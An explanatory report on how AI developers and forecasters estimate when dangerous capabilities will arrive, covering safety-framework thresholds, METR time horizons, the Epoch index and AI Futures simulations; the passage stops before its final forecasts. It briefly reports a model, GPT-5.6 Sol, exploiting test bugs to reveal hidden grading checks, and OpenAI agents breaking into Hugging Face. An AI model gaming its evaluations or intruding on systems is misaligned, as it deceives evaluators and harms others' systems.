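# How AI developers estimate when dangerous capabilities will arrive, and what they do with the estimates

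## What is being forecast and the forms a forecast can take

The companies that build the most capable AI models try to estimate when their models will be able to do dangerous things, such as help a novice make a biological weapon, break into well-defended computer systems, or carry out AI research on their own. They want the estimates early because protections take time to build and must be ready before a model becomes dangerous. Nobody knows the dates, and people express their uncertainty as a single year, a range, a set of odds, or a story about how events might unfold. Two people who hold the same belief can seem to disagree because they express it in different forms.

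Developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind make estimates about their own models, using test results that few outsiders see. Outside evaluators check some of this work. The best known is METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, which has piloted risk assessments with five large developers. It also measures the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete. Research groups such as Epoch AI collect data on trends in AI, and forecasting bodies such as the website Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute gather probabilities from experts and practised forecasters. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess dangerous levels of capability, as METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) records. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks its signatories for measurable risk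 tiers and estimates of when their models will reach them.

### Capabilities, evaluations and thresholds

A dangerous capability is something a model can do, or can help a person do, that could lead to severe harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

A capability evaluation tests whether a model has a dangerous capability. METR describes several kinds of test that Anthropic ran on an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for biological weapons. Uplift trials looked at how much the model helped novices, where uplift is the improvement in what a person or team can do with AI compared with working without it. Anthropic also tested how far the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on LAB-Bench, a public set of biology questions. Good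 evaluators give a model tools and extra computing power before they conclude that it has failed, because an attacker would also try to draw out everything it can do.

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer's safety framework, a published policy, calls for stronger protections. METR counted twelve companies with such a framework in December 2025. Nine had capability thresholds, and eight had conditions under which the company would halt development.

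For example, the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has a threshold for AI systems that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and use, chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. Anthropic's protections for this threshold include classifiers (separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs), exemptions for vetted users, rewards for people who report ways around the safeguards, and security controls against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

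No test measures that threshold directly, because it concerns what a person could do in the world, and no responsible laboratory will give a novice a real pathogen to find out. Evaluators use proxy tests instead, and someone then has to judge what the results imply. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) says that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis", and Anthropic declines to specify in much detail beforehand which evaluations will settle the matter. Someone who projects a test score forward to 2028 therefore still has to argue that a given score corresponds to the threshold, and that argument can be wrong even if the projection is accurate.

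### Capability, harm and protection have different dates

Someone who asks when AI will be able to help make a biological weapon may mean the date a model gains the capability, the date someone is harmed through it, or the date by which protections need to be, and will be, ready. OpenAI's framework has separate columns for capability, harm and protections. A model reaches the upper threshold for cybersecurity, labeled "Critical", if, for example, it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help. The harm OpenAI associates with this threshold is a catastrophe from attackers who break into military or industrial systems, or into OpenAI's own. As protection, OpenAI is to halt further development until it has specified safeguards good enough for that level.

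Harm depends on more than a model's capability. Someone has to want to cause it, get access to the model, get past the safeguards and carry out whatever steps the model cannot. Google therefore assesses inherent risk, which is what a model could contribute with no protections in place, separately from residual risk, which is what remains once the protections are working. In judging residual risk, Google may consider how widely it plans to release the model, how often people have attempted that kind of misuse, and whether rival models already offer the same ability with weaker safeguards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues more generally that the size of the risk depends on what developers and societies do, and rejects the picture of AI as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster.

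A capability can arrive years before it causes any harm, or never cause any. Harm can also occur before a model reaches the highest capability threshold. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The following month, OpenAI announced that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached Critical, its highest capability level, in cybersecurity. It said Astra had played no part in the break-in.

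Engineering mostly determines when protections will be ready, but the deadline for them depends on the threshold. At OpenAI's lower threshold, "High", the safeguards against misuse have to work before the company releases the model. At the Critical threshold they have to work while the company is still developing it, which can be many months sooner. Events in 2026 showed how easily capability gets ahead of protections. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company had stopped one stage of training on its latest models for two weeks, and was still holding back its largest planned run, while it strengthened its monitoring and security. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story of 30 November 2026, Amodei also put off the initial training of Anthropic's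 next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would extend the delay if safety work had not gone far enough by then.

Planning depends more on whether protections will be ready before a dangerous capability arrives than on either date alone. A capability that arrives in 2027 is manageable if the protections are ready in 2026, but one that arrives in 2032 is not if the protections take until 2033.

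### One belief in several forms

Suppose that at the start of December 2026 a forecaster gives one well-defined capability a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027, a 50% chance by the end of 2028 and a 90% chance by the start of 2035. These three estimates are points on a probability distribution, which describes how likely every possible arrival date is.

To get the whole distribution, the forecaster has to fill in the gaps between the points. The three dates are 7, 25 and 97 months away, so each wait is a little under four times the one before. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, has this pattern. One with a median wait of 25 months and a spread, σ, of 1.03 passes close to all three points. Other curves would fit too, and would divide the probability between neighbouring years somewhat differently, so the figures below show one reasonable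 way to fill the gaps.

| Form | The same belief, stated in that form |
|---|---|
| Probability distribution | 26% for 2027, 24% for 2028, 15% for 2029, 10% for 2030, 16% for 2031 to 2034, 9% for later |
| 80% interval | Between mid-2027 and the start of 2035 |
| 50% interval | Between December 2027 and February 2031 |
| Point estimate: the most likely date | August 2027 |
| Point estimate: the median | End of 2028 |
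| Point estimate: the mean | June 2030 |

An interval is a range that contains the true value with a stated probability. Without that probability, a reader can't tell how much confidence a forecaster has in "some time between 2027 and 2035". The table has two quite different ranges that express the same beliefs.

A point estimate is a single figure for an uncertain quantity, and here three respectable point estimates span almost three years. The cause is the long late tail. The capability cannot arrive in the past, so the early side of the curve is short and steep, while the late side trails off through the 2030s and beyond. The most likely date, or mode, is where the curve is highest, and on this curve that is early. The median splits the probability in half. The mean is an average in which every possible date counts in proportion to its probability, so a small chance of a very late date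 pulls it a long way. For a lognormal curve with median wait *m*, the formulas are short:

- most likely wait = *m* × e^(−σ²), here about 9 months
- mean wait = *m* × e^(σ²/2), here about 42 months

If a forecaster moves the latest tenth of the probability ten years later, the mean moves one year later, while the median and the mode (the most likely year) stay the same. If the forecaster allows even a small chance that the capability never arrives, the forecast has no finite mean. This is one good reason forecasters usually quote medians. Because the median and the mode can differ within a single forecast, a reader who compares one person's median with another's most likely year may find a disagreement where there is none.

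Suppose a journalist shortens this forecast to "2028". Most listeners will think the capability is due during 2028, but the forecaster gives that about a 24% chance, and on this curve another year is more likely. The short version also leaves out the 10% chance that the capability arrives within seven months and the similar chance that it doesn't arrive before 2035. A company that expects to finish its protections in mid-2028 might hear "2028" and think it has enough time, when the forecaster gives about a 40% chance that the capability arrives before the protections are ready.

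The shortened version also causes confusion later. If the capability has not arrived by the end of 2028, people will call the forecast wrong, although the forecaster thought this exactly as likely as not. One event cannot show whether a 50% probability was well judged. That takes many forecasts and a check on calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If the forecaster has learned nothing by then except that the capability is not here yet, only the half of the original probability that fell after 2028 is left, and its midpoint is February 2031. To anyone who remembers only the headline, the date will seem to have slipped by two years, but the forecaster has only ruled out the dates that have passed.

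Unlike all of these, a scenario is a described course of events that people use for planning, and it need not carry a probability. Planners at a developer might write one in which, in the spring of 2027, they find that an internal model can break into hardened systems, while the security upgrade is four months from completion and a rival is about to release something comparable. They can then ask who would decide what, and in which order, and they may discover that nobody has the authority to stop a training run at a weekend. The exercise can be worth doing even if the scenario is unlikely. A detailed scenario always is, because each added detail can only lower the chance that the whole sequence occurs. Readers misinterpret a scenario when they take its year as its writers' median forecast for when the capability will arrive.

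### Forecasts, targets and determinations

A forecast is what someone expects to happen, while a target is what they are aiming for, and people often set targets they expect to miss. A determination is a finding, usually by the developer, that a threshold has or has not been met. All three can concern the same capability and year, so they are easy to confuse in a news report.

Anthropic's plans for security and alignment work are targets. The company describes the entries in its Frontier Safety Roadmap as "not hard commitments but rather public goals", and says it will grade its progress on them publicly. According to its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026), it had achieved two of these goals by April 2026, including the launch of a set of ambitious research projects. A reader who treats such a goal as a forecast will think the company is more confident than it has said it is. Targets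 and forecasts are harder to separate for capabilities, because a developer partly controls what it is forecasting. When Anthropic delays a training run by six weeks, its next model's capabilities will probably arrive later, and no outside forecaster could have predicted that from a trend.

Determinations vary in strength. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold for automated AI research, but admitted in the same notice that ruling the threshold out with confidence was becoming harder and relied on more subjective assessments than it would like. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out the Critical level for its model Astra. This was weaker than a positive finding. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*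 (2026) reported that the assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI had not classified the model as Critical. OpenAI still tightened its security and paused the internal work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements.

A forecaster has to say which event is being forecast. The day a model gains an ability, the day its developer can no longer rule the ability out, and the day the developer formally declares the threshold met may be months apart. A forecast that doesn't specify the event is hard to score later, because the forecaster can usually find an interpretation under which it came true.

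A determination can rest on a forecast. Anthropic's policy on AI-accelerated research applies if the company comes to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of AI progress, provided that automation plausibly accounts for much of it. In the autumn of 2026, while preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic first issued a forecast, telling investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. On 10 November it reported its determination that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The day before, it had published an assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both statements can be true, because the assessment concerns a single model and the determination concerns where the company expects its research to go.

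## Extending measured trends in AI capability

The most direct way to forecast a capability is to measure it in successive models and extend the trend. Few AI measures stay useful for the years this requires, because models often go from failing a test to passing nearly all of it within a year or two. METR's time horizon has lasted longer than most. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. Epoch AI instead combines the results of many tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

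### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest, such as picking out which of four files is a script, take a person a few seconds. One of the harder ones, which takes about eight hours, is to improve a program that tests financial trades so that it runs thirty times faster.

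METR first finds out how long each task takes a person. It hired professionals with about five years' experience on average and timed them on the tasks. It uses the geometric mean of their successful times, which limits the effect of one very slow attempt. For tasks with no successful human attempt, researchers estimate the time. An AI model with tools for running code then attempts every task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.

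Models pass most of the short tasks and fewer of the long ones. METR summarises this pattern by fitting a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the model's success rate *p*:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the success rate is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. For a model with a horizon of 16 hours and a β of 1, the curve gives an 80% chance of success on a four-hour task and a 20% chance on a 64-hour task, so its 80% time horizon is four hours. A flatter curve puts the 50% and 80% horizons further apart. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. The gap was wider for Claude Opus 4.5, a model of late 2025. METR gave it a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's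 Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

A 16-hour horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, though people often take it to mean that the model can work alone for 16 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents usually finish several times faster than a person would. The 50% success rate is an average over tasks that vary widely. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks of about that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

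Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. A straight line on a logarithmic scale means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time. The horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for o3, released in April 2025. Across the leading models from GPT-2 through o3, the fitted doubling time is 207 days, or about seven months.

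The confidence interval comes from the bootstrap, a method that repeats the whole calculation on tasks and attempts drawn at random from the real ones, with repeats allowed. Across 10,000 draws, the middle 95% of the doubling times ran from 166 to 240 days. The intervals for single models' horizons are much wider, typically a factor of two in each direction. The slope is more certain because an unusually easy set of tasks raises every model's horizon and leaves the line about as steep. In a January note (METR, 2026), one of the paper's main authors says he has no idea whether the true horizon of Opus 4.5 is three and a half hours or six and a half, but he stands by the long-run slope.

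### Which stretch of the past to extend

Later estimates of the doubling time are shorter. In January, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, a larger suite of 228 tasks, and fitted the line from several starting years. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's newest update, came out in November and adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that the horizon on these tasks has been doubling about every 3.6 months and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

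| Published | Models in the fit | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days (95% interval 166 to 240) |
| January 2026 | From 2019 | 196 days |
| January 2026 | From 2023 | 131 days (95% interval 107 to 161) |
| January 2026 | From 2024 | 89 days |
| November 2026 | Recent models | About 3.6 months, or 110 days |

The January figures differ only in the start date of the trend line, but they imply 13-fold, nearly 50-fold or nearly 300-fold growth over two years. Anyone extending the trend has to decide which measured period the future will resemble.

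The argument for a late start is that in 2024 developers began to rely much more on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and gets a reward for correct answers. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the January update, estimates a doubling time of about 3.5 months from the models of 2024 and 2025. It also notes that the Epoch Capabilities Index, which covers far more than coding, began to rise about twice as fast in early 2024. But a late start leaves few models to fit. Kwa and colleagues had only seven for 2024 and early 2025 and put little confidence in the result. The faster pace might also be temporary. *METR Time Horizons* predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizeable share of computing power and could no longer grow faster than everything else. The November figure shows no sign of that slowdown so far.

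The choice of tasks also affects the measured trend. For models since 2023, the old suite gave a doubling time of 165 days and the new one 131. The new tasks lowered METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend steeper. Kwa and colleagues found an even larger effect when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming problems. Horizons on those problems doubled about every 70 days, probably because the people who estimated the task lengths underestimated the easy ones.

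### A worked extrapolation

Kwa and colleagues extended their trend line to tasks of 167 hours, about one working month. They chose a month partly because that is roughly when a new employee starts to be useful, and they could not rule out that a model with this horizon would be capable of catastrophic harm. Their central estimate for when models would reach this horizon was mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. The interval covers only noise in the data, not changes in the trend or differences between test tasks and real work, which they considered the larger sources of uncertainty.

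The same calculation works with later figures. In March 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Going from a horizon of *h* hours to 167 hours takes log₂(167/*h*) doublings, and multiplying that number by the doubling time gives the wait. The table first uses a doubling time of 105 days, close to both recent estimates of about three and a half months, and then the original seven months.

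| Starting horizon | Doubling time | Doublings needed | Wait | Date, counting from mid-March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 105 days | 3.4 | 355 days | March 2027 |
| 8.5 hours | 105 days | 4.3 | 451 days | June 2027 |
| 55 hours | 105 days | 1.6 | 168 days | August 2026 |
| 16 hours | 7 months | 3.4 | 720 days | March 2028 |

These dates only illustrate how the uncertainty spreads. They are not a forecast, because 16 hours is a lower bound. An error in the starting horizon shifts the date by the same amount however distant the target. If the true horizon is twice as long, the date comes one doubling time sooner. An error in the doubling time shifts the date more the more distant the target. For a month-long task, the date varies by more than nine months across METR's interval for one model, and by a year between two defensible doubling times.

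The earliest date in the table has already passed, but GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon is a working week (40 hours), still well short of a month. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach a month in about seven and a half months.

The forecast date also depends on whether the extrapolation starts from the newest model or from the fitted line. Record-setting models tend to lie above the line, so starting from them tends to give earlier dates. With the original 207-day doubling time, an extrapolation from o3 alone would have reached 167 hours at the end of 2028, about half a year before the date Kwa and colleagues got from the line.

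### Why the measure fails near the top of the suite

To find where the curve crosses 50%, METR needs tasks that the model usually passes and tasks that it usually fails. If a model passes nearly everything, METR can tell that its horizon is long but not how long. Time Horizon 1.1 has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and people had successfully completed five of them under timed conditions. None takes more than 30 hours.

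Because there are so few long tasks, a handful of results can change the estimate a great deal. Shashwat Goel gives an early example in *How to game the METR plot*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed nearly 60% of the tasks between one and two hours long and none between two and four hours, and the fitted curve put its horizon at 59 minutes. Only 14 tasks were between one and four hours long, so a developer that trained on similar problems could have raised its model's estimated horizon a lot.

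By early 2026 the problem had reached the leading models. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reported that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. In March, METR (2026) examined how much this estimate depended on its own choices. Counting every task shorter than 15 minutes as passed lowered the horizon from 12 hours to 9, even though it improved the model's record, because the fitted curve fell more steeply without a few failures on trivial tasks. Leaving out the tasks that METR had published reduced the estimate to about 7 hours. Errors in the estimated task lengths might account for another 30%, though METR's analyst could not rule out anything between zero and 60%. Most reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizons of recent models, but the results generally stayed within the published intervals.

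Cheating also makes the time horizon harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model often exploited bugs in the test, for example to reveal the hidden checks that would grade its answer. The estimated horizon was 11.3 hours (interval 5 to 40) if METR counted these attempts as failures, 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400) if it discarded them, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement.

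METR described the suite as "nearly saturated" in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), and since May its website has carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Longer tasks would help, but timing a month-long task would require paying a skilled person, preferably several, for a month. The existing human timings took several researcher-years. One METR researcher, commenting on *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, expects the difficulty to grow exponentially while the results become less valid, because few tasks that take a person more than 16 hours are fully self-contained.

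The full title of METR's November update adds that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The difficulty now extends to work that no program can grade. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Such tests provide some evidence about research judgment, but they depend on human graders, and their results don't convert naturally into hours.

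METR has also tried measuring AI capability in dollars. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes this "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which an AI agent and human researchers get the same improvement for the same money. Below that budget, the agent is cheaper. METR tested the metric on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and estimated the human cost at about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Six models had expenditure horizons between zero and $3,300. The metric avoids using a pass mark that every model eventually clears, but so far the result comes from a single, highly optimised problem, and the estimate of human costs is very uncertain.

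### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Any single benchmark stops measuring progress once models score near its maximum, so Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. It uses a statistical method similar to the one examiners use to compare pupils who sat different exams. The method assigns each AI model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty, choosing the values so that the difference between them best predicts the model's score. Epoch can add a new, hard benchmark once some models have been tested on both it and older ones, so the index can keep rising after models have reached the top of the older benchmarks. However, the index has no natural unit, and a score of 170 does not correspond to any particular thing a model can do.

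In September 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Its newsletter reported on 11 November that Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic had released two days earlier, scored 174, beating GPT-6 Astra's record of 169. That five-point gain would have taken about four months at the old rate, and Epoch found that the new score was above the earlier trend. On 17 November Epoch reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with Fable 5.2. High scores from two companies are better evidence of acceleration than a high score from one. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also found faster progress inside Anthropic, but a few weeks of record scores are not enough to establish a new rate.

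Forecasters sometimes convert the index into time horizons. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* describes a rule of thumb that about five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon among the models METR has measured. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double 2.8 times a year, or once every 130 days, which is close to METR's figure for models since 2023. The agreement is reassuring, but it isn't independent confirmation because the rule comes from the same models.

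The conversion is riskier for a model outside the range of data used to derive it. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converted the model's jump in the index into almost three doublings, giving a 50% horizon of 87 hours. It also worked out what would follow if horizons now doubled every month, but warned against putting much confidence in any extrapolation from so little data. METR measured an early version in March and published the result in May, but the suite could not measure horizons as long as 87 hours, so the result neither confirmed nor refuted the estimate.

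### Exponential, faster or levelling off

METR fits an exponential because it described the data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. That comparison predates most of the recent models. A single exponential cannot describe a doubling time that falls from seven months to under four, but two exponentials with a break in 2024 could, as could a curve whose doubling time keeps shrinking. Too few leading models have come out since 2024 to tell these two apart with any confidence.

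The theoretical case for a steepening curve is that an AI able to do everything people can do would have no limit on task length, so its horizon would be infinite. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so growth would have to become faster than exponential at some point. The METR author's January note calls this a good argument. He adds that there is little data on how much faster growth would be, and that one simulation model's date for automated coding varies between 2028 and 2050 depending on that assumption.

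*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that the steepening is already visible if the horizon is defined as the task length up to which a model is as reliable as a person. With that definition, a faster-than-exponential curve fits the data better than an exponential one. The reason for comparing models with people is that people also fail more often as tasks get longer, so a fixed 50% pass mark is a stricter standard for long tasks than for short ones. The post also says that the evidence for faster-than-exponential growth in METR's own measure is weak.

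Other forecasters expect growth to level off, following an S-curve. METR replies that it has seen no slowdown, and that because the first half of an S-curve looks like an exponential, tiny differences in the data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. This is a good reason to distrust any estimate of the ceiling, but it does not show that there is no ceiling.

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model what could make the trend level off, rather than fitting a curve to it. In their model, horizons depend on training compute (the amount of computation used to train a model) and on better algorithms, which themselves take compute to find. Both horizons and compute grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. In their model, this implies that the two growth rates are proportional, so if compute grows half as fast, horizons take twice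 as long to double. A slowdown in compute is plausible, because compute cannot keep growing at this rate for many more years without costing trillions of dollars. However, the result depends on an assumption that rules out AI research accelerating through software alone, a possibility that worries many forecasters.

The shape of the trend matters more the further ahead a forecast looks. Suppose the horizon starts at 16 hours, the first doubling takes 105 days, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the same time, or 10% more. A 167-hour horizon then arrives after about 315, 355 or 400 days, and a horizon of 2,000 hours, a working year, after about 550, 730 or 990 days. For the next year or so, the starting point and the recent doubling time matter more than the dispute over shape, but forecasts beyond that depend heavily on the shape assumed.

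### From clean tasks to real work

METR's tasks are self-contained, come with clear instructions and have answers that a program can check. Most work is messier. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the situation changes during the work. Models did worse on messy tasks than on clean ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. If this holds for real jobs, the trend gives the right pace of improvement but overstates how capable models are at any given time.

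The comparison with people also depends on who is timed. When METR tried its method on problems from its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code, and the models' results matched the contractors' times. A task that METR measures at 16 hours might therefore take an expert who knows the project one to three hours. The type of task matters too, since horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software.

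In 2026 developers began to publish results from their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. By this measure, the 50% horizon on real research was at most a few hours, while the benchmark figure was approaching or had reached a working week.

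Naam concludes from these data that the famous charts are badly misleading. He estimates that the 80% horizon is about 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear or impossible requests, and about nine minutes inside Google. Estimates that convert the Epoch index into METR horizons are 33 and 41 times longer. A constant 33-fold gap would delay real-world capability by five doublings, or about a year and a half if each doubling takes 105 days. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

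OpenAI's own figures show task length growing faster at lower success rates. Its agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than on two-to-four-hour tasks in March, so the length of task they could complete at those rates more than doubled in seven months. That is at least as fast as METR's original trend. Capability may be growing quickly for work where a human can catch the failures, and more slowly for work that has to be right nearly every time. Researchers also hand over a different mix of tasks as agents improve, so either growth rate is hard to estimate from a few months of data.

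### From a score to a danger

No safety framework sets a capability threshold at a 167-hour time horizon, and METR's suite has no tasks that involve making a pathogen. The time horizon is most relevant to automated AI research and cyberattacks, where the dangerous work is software work. Even for AI research, the METR author warns that doubling the horizon does not double the amount of automation, since the remaining failures may be more complicated and take people longer to fix. Month-long projects also usually involve other people, while none of the tasks in the older suites did.

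The success rate that matters depends on the danger too. An attacker looking for software flaws can run a model a thousand times, easily check whether an attack works, and needs only one success, so the 50% horizon understates what the model can do. Someone growing a pathogen may have few attempts and no easy way to tell what went wrong, and would need much higher reliability. METR's *Progress Report* (June 2026) found a similar divide by type of work. Agents completed projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to verify, including finding software vulnerabilities, but were significantly weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating an adversary.

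Evaluators use the trend when they lack a reliable measurement. When METR could not robustly measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, it used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. It therefore concluded that Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. This was reasonable for a model that looked ordinary by other measures, but the same argument would be least reliable for a model that broke sharply from the trend.

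## Simulation models of when AI research will be automated

Extending a trend works only while the causes of past progress keep operating at the same rate. They may not, because AI models now do part of the work of building their successors, and they do more of it as they improve. Some forecasters therefore build simulations that specify how computing power, researchers and AI assistance combine to produce better AI. In each simulation, the better AI speeds up the next round of research, and the forecasters see when it reaches a milestone.

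The best-known example comes from the AI Futures Project, which Daniel Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI in 2024. In April 2025, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described in detail how AI might take over AI research during 2027 and become superintelligent within the year. Eli Lifland and others published a quantitative forecast alongside the story. In December the group replaced that forecast with a new simulation, the *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025).

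The forecasts concern a series of milestones:

- Automated Coder: the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The April 2025 forecast used a similar but somewhat stronger milestone, the superhuman coder.
- Superhuman AI Researcher: the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers without any AI.
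- Top-Expert-Dominating AI: an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group also calls this AGI.
- Superintelligence: an AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

### How the simulation works

The AI Futures Model starts from projections of the computing power and human researchers available for AI development. It tracks progress as effective compute, which counts a better algorithm as if it were extra computing power. If a new algorithm reaches the same ability with half the computation, effective compute doubles. The simulation then repeats a loop:

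1. AI agents at the current level of ability do some of the coding, which adds to the work of the human engineers.
2. Coding labour, computing power for experiments and "research taste" (skill at choosing which experiments to run) determine how fast algorithms improve.
3. Better algorithms and more computing power raise effective compute.
4. The next AI is more capable, so it does more of the coding and has better research taste.

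Research speeds up less than coding does, because engineers who write code twice as fast still have to wait for their experiments to run. A company also has to train a new model before it benefits from a better algorithm. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead added this delay to their model in August 2026 (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*), which made very fast takeoffs less likely.

The loop doesn't determine how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs, so the forecasters have to estimate it using an outside measure, which they call an anchor. The December version used METR's time horizon. The AI Futures Project now sees "huge weaknesses" in this anchor, since nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. In August it added coding uplift and revenue as anchors.

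Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. In the simplest version of the method, uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.2, doublings. That is about 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028. The table shows the effect of changing one estimate at a time.

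| Change to Kokotajlo's estimates | Doublings | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| An Automated Coder needs an uplift of 32, the full model's median | 5.0 | September 2028 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 4.2 | November 2027 |
| Uplift is already 4, as Anthropic's staff estimated in April | 2.7 | September 2027 |
| Uplift is only 1.2, the top of the range in a METR study | 6.6 | May 2029 |
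| Uplift is only 1.04, the bottom of that range | 8.9 | Spring 2030 |

The forecast date barely depends on the uplift needed for an Automated Coder, but it shifts by two and a half years depending on the estimate of today's uplift, which is hard to measure. METR thinks its own figures are too low, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to join a study that might deprive them of it. Anthropic's staff may well overestimate their uplift. The estimate of the doubling time is also unreliable. It rests partly on a rise from 1.25 to 4 in seven months in Anthropic's surveys, but the lower figure is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of its coding tool and the higher one is a geometric mean.

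The revenue anchor is based on the leading developer's revenue, which has so far grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The forecasters extrapolate this relationship and guess how much a company would be earning when it had just automated coding. Each forecaster then combines the results from the three anchors using their own weights, with the most weight on uplift.

All three anchors gave Kokotajlo much the same date, which made him slightly more confident. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent estimates would be, because the same person chose the parameters each time and the three versions share the same loop and the same projections of computing power. The group tried not to look at the results while choosing parameters, but Lifland had seen those of the simple uplift model before he set his. The group concedes that there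 may be some bias.

Since nobody knows the true parameter values, each forecaster assigns every parameter a probability distribution. The computer draws a value for each parameter, runs the simulation, records the dates, and repeats with new draws. The recorded dates form the output distribution. Its median can differ considerably from the date produced by a single run with every parameter set to its median.

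Finally, the forecasters adjust the output for whatever they think the model leaves out. Brendan Halstead found its 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 too confident and lowered it to 60%. These were the adjusted forecasts in August 2026:

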